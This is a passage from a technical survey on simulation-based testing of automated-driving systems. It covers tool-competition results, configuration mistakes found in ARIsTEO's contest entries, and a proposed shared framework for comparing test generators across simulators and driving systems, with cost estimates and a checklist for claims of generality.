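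In 2026, entrants had to put the tests in order, with likely failures first. The main measure is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If m of n tests fail and TFᵢ is the position of the i-th failing test, then

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ) / (n·m) + 1 / (2n)

For example, if only the first and third of ten tests fail, the score is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. A random order scores 0.5 on average.

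*SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest's one entrant, ITEP4SDC, returned an order for 5,941 sets of tests and failed on 35,659. Four more tools entered the ICST contest, and *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) compares them with ITEP4SDC and a random order.

| Tool | Average APFD when it worked | Share of test sets it could order |
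|---|---|---|
| RoadFury | 0.80 | 100% |
| ITEP4SDC | 0.79 | 14.3% |
| EagleSemble | 0.78 | 14.5% |
| RTE4SDC | 0.77 | 100% |
| KSERESNET | 0.62 | 100% |
| Random order | 0.50 | 100% |

The averages exclude the sets on which a tool failed. If a developer used a random order whenever EagleSemble returned nothing, EagleSemble's average would drop to about 0.54, below KSERESNET's 0.62.

When m of n tests fail, the highest possible APFD is 1 − m/(2n), because only one failing test can come first. If 40% of the tests fail, no order can score above 0.80. Neither report gives the share of failing tests, so it is hard to tell how much RoadFury's score could be improved. SensoDat is also public, so an entrant could have trained a tool on the same tests that later appeared in the contest, even though the organisers kept their selection secret.

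### What ARIsTEO's entries revealed

The ARCH workshop runs a yearly contest for tools that test models of physical systems and their controllers. In its falsification category, a tool gets a model and a requirement written as a formula, and searches for inputs that break the requirement. A typical requirement is that the distance between two cars stays above a limit throughout a given period.

Nejati and colleagues describe how ARIsTEO, a surrogate-assisted tool by some of the same researchers, performed in a competition in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The competition used 27 requirements across seven Simulink models, including an automatic transmission, a fuel controller, a row of cars chasing each other and a wind turbine. Each tool made 50 attempts per requirement in the first two years and 10 in the third. The results list how many attempts found a violation and how many simulations those attempts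 took on average.

For most requirements, ARIsTEO's results were similar from year to year. The team traced the sharp changes to mistakes in its own settings, such as two swapped variables in the car-chasing model. The table lists the results for inputs in the format the contest prescribed.

| Model | Mistake | Violations with the mistake | Violations after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network controller | The requirement covered the time from 1 to 18 instead of from 1 to 37 | 50 of 50 attempts, after 63 simulations on average | 10 of 10, after 117 simulations |
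| Neural-network controller, second requirement | The inputs had the range meant for the first requirement | 50 of 50, always in the first simulation | 0 of 10 |
| Fuel controller | A wrong input range in 2020, and input values in the wrong order in 2021 | 50 of 50 in both years | 0 of 10 |
| Chasing cars | A reversed condition and a simulation that was too short | 50 of 50, always in the first simulation | 0 of 50 |

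In three of these cases, the tool went from finding violations every time to finding none. Someone who read only the 2020 results might have concluded that ARIsTEO was excellent at testing the fuel controller. The wrong time interval was harder to notice because the corrected test still failed every time, but took longer to do so.

The organisers started validating results in 2021, according to *ARCH-COMP 2022 Category Report* (2022), but three of the four mistakes still affected ARIsTEO's results that year. The 2022 contest removed the limit of 300 simulations per attempt, but ARIsTEO's team kept to it so that its results would be comparable with earlier years. This put the tool at a disadvantage against competitors that could search for longer.

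### What contests add and what they leave out

Published code lets other people repeat an experiment, but they may never do so. ARIsTEO's code was public, but its developers found the mistakes because repeated contests led them to compare their results over three years. Contests also show whether a tool works on computers other than its developers' own. ITEP4SDC's average score looks excellent, but the tool often returned nothing.

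In a contest, each team also adapts its own algorithm. This avoids the problem in DriveTester, where the developers of one algorithm adapted the others. In the road contests, entrants could practise with the simulator and both driving systems, but they did not know the final settings, so it was harder to tune a generator to them.

Researchers continue to use the contest software after the contest ends. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) uses the 2023 contest set-up as a benchmark, with the same simulator version and check for valid roads. The 6,122 tests that Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues analysed also came from contest generators.

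But the road contests met only some of the conditions for a fair comparison. Their 2023 and 2024 reports include no random-search baseline and no significance tests, and each ranking is based on only five or six runs per system. The closest thing to a baseline was Swat in 2021, which joined random road segments without any search and found fewer than three failures per run on average.

The set-up is also narrow. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues note that the rules exclude junctions and roundabouts. The roads have no other traffic, the weather never changes, and only leaving the lane counts as a failure. All the road contests used BeamNG.tech, so they did not test whether a generator's failures would recur in another simulator. ARCH covers a wider range of systems, but its Simulink models do not include a complete driving system with cameras and traffic.

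Some techniques that make a generator successful in these contests are of no use elsewhere. CRAG, for example, builds roads by combining segments of different lengths and curvatures. This would not have helped in the valet parking test, which varied only the two speeds and the pedestrian's waiting time.

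## Specifying a shared experimentation framework

The road contests ran every entry in BeamNG.tech, so they can't show whether a ranking would hold in another simulator. To find out, researchers would have to vary the algorithm, the simulator and the driving system separately, which is practical only with software that makes all three easy to swap.

### The 2023 argument

Nejati and colleagues made the case for such software in 2023, arguing that researchers evaluate most test generators on "a small subset, or even a single, simulator and ADAS". Results can change with the simulator or the driving system, so the field needs a framework for running the same algorithms with many of each.

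Three replications support the claim that results can change, since all of them found differences. The valet parking study kept the simulator and changed the driving system, the PeVi study did the reverse, and *Mind the Gap!* moved from a simulator to a model car. Nejati and colleagues also cite work on drones by Mandrioli and colleagues, in which model, software and hardware tests gave notably different results and were good at revealing different faults.

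The claim about most test generators is a judgement rather than a count. Nejati and colleagues sorted 14 techniques into eight categories, none of which records how many simulators or driving systems a study used.

More recent work suggests they were roughly right. In November 2026, Sorokin and colleagues still wrote that testing typically relies on one simulator. In their SimFusion experiments, each driving system ran in only one pair of simulators, so a difference in results between Autoware Mini and FrenetiX could come from either the system or the simulators.

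The MultiSim experiments come closer to what Nejati and colleagues asked for. Sorokin and colleagues ran every steering system in each simulator and each pair of simulators, but only for lane keeping on roads without traffic.

### Eight requirements

The problems described in earlier sections suggest what a shared framework would need:

1. **A simulator-neutral scenario format.** It describes the road, the road users, the triggers and the inputs that may vary, in fixed units and coordinates.
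2. **Adapters with declared capabilities.** Each simulator's adapter lists what the simulator can model, so that the framework refuses to run a wet-road test in CommonRoad instead of recording a meaningless pass. Lambertenghi and colleagues also want tool developers to document the dependencies that simulators share, such as a common tyre model.
3. **One interface for driving systems.** Each system receives sensor data and returns a driving command. It also declares which sensors it needs and any extra outputs, such as how certain it is that it has detected a pedestrian.
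4. **Common oracles and measures.** One program calculates verdicts and scores from the recorded positions and speeds. It needs a separate result for runs that crash, because a crash of the simulator is neither a pass nor a failure of the car.
5. **Logged versions and seeds.** The log covers the simulator, driving system, maps, software libraries and settings. After an update, it shows which earlier comparisons may need repeating.
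6. **Alignment checks.** Before the main experiment, the framework compares the paths of scripted road users across simulators.
7. **A repeat rule.** It fixes how often each scenario runs and how the results combine into a verdict.
8. **Stored raw traces.** A trace is the step-by-step record of a run. Other researchers can use it to apply a different oracle or group the failures differently without simulating anything.

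A common interface does not guarantee that a driving system will work in every simulator. MultiSim first used a version of TCP trained in CARLA, but the model failed consistently in BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity and had to be retrained on more than 62,000 samples from those three simulators. A retrained network is in effect a new driving system, so the log should also identify its training data.

MultiSim also checked that each steering system could drive properly in every simulator by running it ten times on each of 16 roads. No system failed, and each system's largest distance from the lane centre varied by less than 0.7 m. Without such a check, an algorithm might appear to find many failures in one simulator only because the system cannot drive there.

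### A minimal interface

The following pseudocode runs one search. The alignment check comes first and covers all the simulators in the experiment.

```
check_alignment(scenario, simulators)

function search(algorithm, simulator, system, scenario, rule, seed):
    stop unless simulator.capabilities cover scenario.needs and system.needs
    log(versions, settings, seed)
    algorithm.start(scenario.input_ranges, seed)
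    while time remains:
        inputs = algorithm.propose()
        results = empty list
        for i = 1 to rule.repeats:
            trace = run(simulator, system, scenario, inputs, seed + i)
            store(trace)
            add oracle(trace) and fitness(trace) to results
        algorithm.learn(inputs, rule.combine(results))

function run(simulator, system, scenario, inputs, seed):
    simulator.reset(scenario, inputs, seed)
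    system.reset(seed)
    until the scenario ends:
        command = system.step(simulator.sense())
        simulator.advance(command)
        add positions, speeds, command and system logs to trace
    return trace
```

The algorithm receives only the input ranges and the results, so the same code works with any simulator. The table shows which requirement each part meets, and how far OpenSBT and Drivora meet it, based on the papers by Sorokin and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues. The current software may do more.

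| Part | Requirement | OpenSBT | Drivora |
|---|---|---|---|
| `scenario` | Simulator-neutral format | Partly, since PreScan needed its own file | No, its format is tied to CARLA |
| `capabilities`, `needs` | Declared capabilities | Not described | Not described |
| `system.step()` | One interface for driving systems | No, each system connects through the simulator adapter | Yes |
| `oracle()`, `fitness()` | Common oracles and measures | Yes | Yes, within CARLA |
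| `log()` | Logged versions and seeds | Not described | Saves scenario settings; seeds not described |
| `check_alignment()` | Alignment checks | Not described | Unnecessary with one simulator |
| `rule` | Repeat rule | Not described | Not described |
| `store()` | Stored raw traces | Saves inputs and scores, and plots the paths | Yes |

### What a full experiment costs

Suppose researchers want to compare five algorithms on three driving systems in four simulators, which makes 60 combinations. In the valet parking study, each search took five hours and each algorithm ran ten times. At that rate, the experiment would need 600 searches and 3,000 hours of computing. One machine would take 125 days and eight machines about 16.

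The number of simulations that fit into a five-hour search depends on the set-up. For valet parking, it is about 950. With FrenetiX, only 70 scenarios ran in six hours when every scenario used BeamNG.tech, or about 58 in five hours. At that rate, a search with a population of 50 would end soon after its first round. If every search had to run 950 scenarios at 1.2 minutes each, the speed of the original emergency-braking test, the whole experiment would take 11,400 hours, or 59 days on eight machines.

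Running every scenario three times to deal with flaky results would triple these figures.

The machines may not be interchangeable either. In the MultiSim experiments, BeamNG ran only on Windows, while Udacity would not run on the team's Windows computer. If only one of the eight machines could run BeamNG, that simulator's quarter of the work would take 750 hours, or 31 days, doubling the length of the whole experiment.

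The MultiSim paper reports about 1,395 hours of searching for its three systems and nine methods, plus more than 25 hours for checking over 6,000 failures. The search figure matches ten repeats for every system, but the results for two of the systems come from only six, which would reduce it to 1,053 hours.

Storage is a smaller problem. A ten-second run that records eight numbers for each of five road users 100 times a second takes about 0.3 MB. If each of the 600 searches ran 950 scenarios, the traces would total about 180 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk. Camera images would need far more space, so it may make sense to keep them only for failures.

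Connecting everything may take more resources than the computing. Without a shared interface, the researchers might need a separate set-up for each of the 60 combinations. With one, they need 12 adapters: five for the algorithms, four for the simulators and three for the driving systems. For a study with one of each, a shared interface is extra work, because it requires three adapters instead of one set-up. With two of each, it requires six adapters instead of eight set-ups. Researchers running a single small study therefore have little reason to build a framework, even if the field as a whole would benefit.

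### What a smaller experiment can't detect

Researchers can save time by leaving out combinations or repeats.

| Design | Searches | Hours | Days on eight machines | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination, ten repeats | 600 | 3,000 | 15.6 | Whether results hold for other simulators and systems |
| Every combination, five repeats | 300 | 1,500 | 7.8 | Many of the smaller differences between algorithms |
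| One base set-up, then a change of either the simulator or the system | 300 | 1,500 | 7.8 | What happens when both change |
| A different simulator for each of the three systems | 150 | 750 | 3.9 | Whether the simulator or the system caused a change in ranking |
| One simulator and one system | 50 | 250 | 1.3 | Whether the ranking depends on either |

The third design covers all four simulators and all three systems with half the resources, but it doesn't detect interactions, where the effect of changing the simulator depends on the driving system.

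In the MultiSim results, for example, 99% of failures were valid when DAVE-2 was tested in BeamNG and Donkey. Replacing only Donkey with Udacity lowered that share to 55%, and replacing only DAVE-2 with TCP lowered it to 25%. With both changes the share was 80%, the highest of any simulator pair for TCP, although the two separate results would suggest a very low one.

Cutting the number of repeats preserves these interactions, but too few repeats make a statistically significant result impossible. The lowest possible p-value in a two-sided rank-sum test is 0.008 with five searches per algorithm and 0.10 with three, so with three searches even an algorithm that wins every comparison could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

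The full design is also likely to produce false positives. Five algorithms form ten pairs, and testing each pair in 12 set-ups gives 120 comparisons. Even if all the algorithms were equally good, about six comparisons would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which comparisons matter most, or correct for the number of tests.

A reasonable compromise is to run all the combinations with a few repeats, then add repeats where the ranking seems to change. The added repeats should count as a new experiment, because the researchers chose those combinations for their unusual results.

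### Objections and replies

One objection to a common format is that it hides what each simulator does best. If a scenario can contain only what every simulator supports, it has to leave out BeamNG's damaged cars and CARLA's rain on the camera. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine industry experts from nine companies that give this objection some weight. The study found no fixed testing sequence. Parking and motorway driving needed different scenarios, test environments and criteria, and each environment produced its own kind of evidence. The sample is small, and seven of the nine experts were existing contacts of the researchers.

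Having each simulator declare its capabilities solves part of this problem. The format can have a small common core, such as roads, paths and triggers, and optional extensions for features such as friction or vehicle damage. Tests that use an extension run only on simulators that support it. This preserves each simulator's strengths but doesn't make the simulators comparable. If only BeamNG can simulate a bent wheel, no framework can show whether an algorithm's success at finding such failures carries over to CARLA.

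*Many studies would depend on one platform.* When LGSVL was discontinued, testing methods that researchers had built on it were left without a supported simulator, and abandoning a shared framework could affect many more. A mistake in a shared oracle would also affect every study that used it, whereas teams that write their own oracles are less likely to make the same mistake.

To limit the damage from faults in shared components, the interface and the trace format should be public and simple enough for someone else to reimplement. Researchers could then use stored traces to correct a faulty oracle's verdicts without rerunning the simulations. A faulty fitness function would be harder to repair, because it would have led the search to the wrong scenarios, and the stored traces can't show what the search would have tried with a correct one. For important results, a second team should therefore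 write its own fitness function and repeat some of the searches.

Developers will tune their algorithms to the benchmark, and if everyone uses the same three driving systems, an algorithm can do well by exploiting those systems' weaknesses. Organisers can keep some systems and scenarios secret and replace them regularly. The ARCH contest, for example, dropped its wind turbine model in 2022, and researchers proposed a new pacemaker model for later years. Changing the tests makes scores from different years harder to compare, so part of the set should stay the same.

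*Companies can't share commercial simulators or their own driving systems.* Nejati and colleagues couldn't publish a satellite model because of a non-disclosure agreement, although they published their other models and results. In the OpenSBT paper, Sorokin and colleagues write that testing software is often inaccessible because of intellectual property concerns.

This may be one reason why 80% of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped reported no public material. Of the other 47 studies, 26 released code, five a dataset and two both. The remaining 14 include three that offered only demonstration videos or project pages and four whose data Lambertenghi and colleagues could not confirm as released. At most 28 studies (12%) therefore released code in a repository, and one of those links no longer works. These were studies of the reality gap, so the share may differ for papers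 on testing algorithms. The count also doesn't show how many teams were legally unable to publish and how many simply didn't.

A company could still run the public framework on its own computers and publish the traces. Outsiders could then recalculate the verdicts and scores, though they couldn't run new scenarios. The company could also run algorithms that outsiders submit, as contest organisers do. Neither option helps if the company considers the failures themselves confidential. Each experiment should therefore include at least one open simulator and one open driving system, so that others can repeat part of it.

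*Researchers get little reward for maintenance.* They build their careers on new methods, and keeping old adapters working rarely leads to a paper. Turnover also makes maintenance harder. Different students managed ARIsTEO's contest entries over the years, which helps explain why the team had to work out the same library version twice. Nejati and colleagues say that the community should acknowledge and reward contest organisers. The same would apply to maintainers, but Nejati and colleagues do not say who would pay.

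User demand for a shared framework is also uncertain. Liao and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers and identified seven demands, including more varied rare scenarios and better testing criteria. A shared framework for comparing algorithms is not among them, although Liao and colleagues themselves recommend work on scalable validation frameworks.

This objection is the hardest to answer, because better software design can't create funding. Contest reports give organisers a publication, though, and a small framework costs less to maintain. It would make sense to start with two simulators and two driving systems, and add more only when someone has agreed to maintain the new adapters.

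### A checklist for claims of generality

Readers can ask the following questions when a paper claims that a testing algorithm works in general. The right-hand column applies them to SimFusion, one of the more thorough studies.

| Question | Answer for SimFusion |
|---|---|
| Did every algorithm run with every combination of simulator and driving system? | No. Each driving system ran in only one pair of simulators. |
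| How varied were the tests? | There were three: emergency braking, a car cutting in, and a lane change on a motorway. |
| Did the researchers check that the scenarios matched across simulators? | Yes for Autoware Mini. For FrenetiX, they relied on MultiDrive. |
| Did all the algorithms face the same oracle, fitness functions and time limit? | Yes within each test, but the time limit leaves out the collection of training data. |
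| Did each search run often enough, and do the individual results support the ranking? | Each search ran six times. The results clearly support SimFusion's lead for emergency braking, but not its lead over the surrogate method for FrenetiX. |
| How did the researchers handle flaky results? | They reran scenarios with inconsistent results. A scenario that ran only once could not show any inconsistency. |
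| Did the failures recur elsewhere? | The detailed simulator confirmed failures from the light one. The researchers did not test them in a second detailed simulator or on a physical car. |
| Can another team repeat the experiment? | Largely. The code is public, but BeamNG.tech requires a licence. |
| Does the conclusion go beyond what the researchers tested? | Mostly not. They refer to their own case studies and call for tests with other pairs of simulators. |
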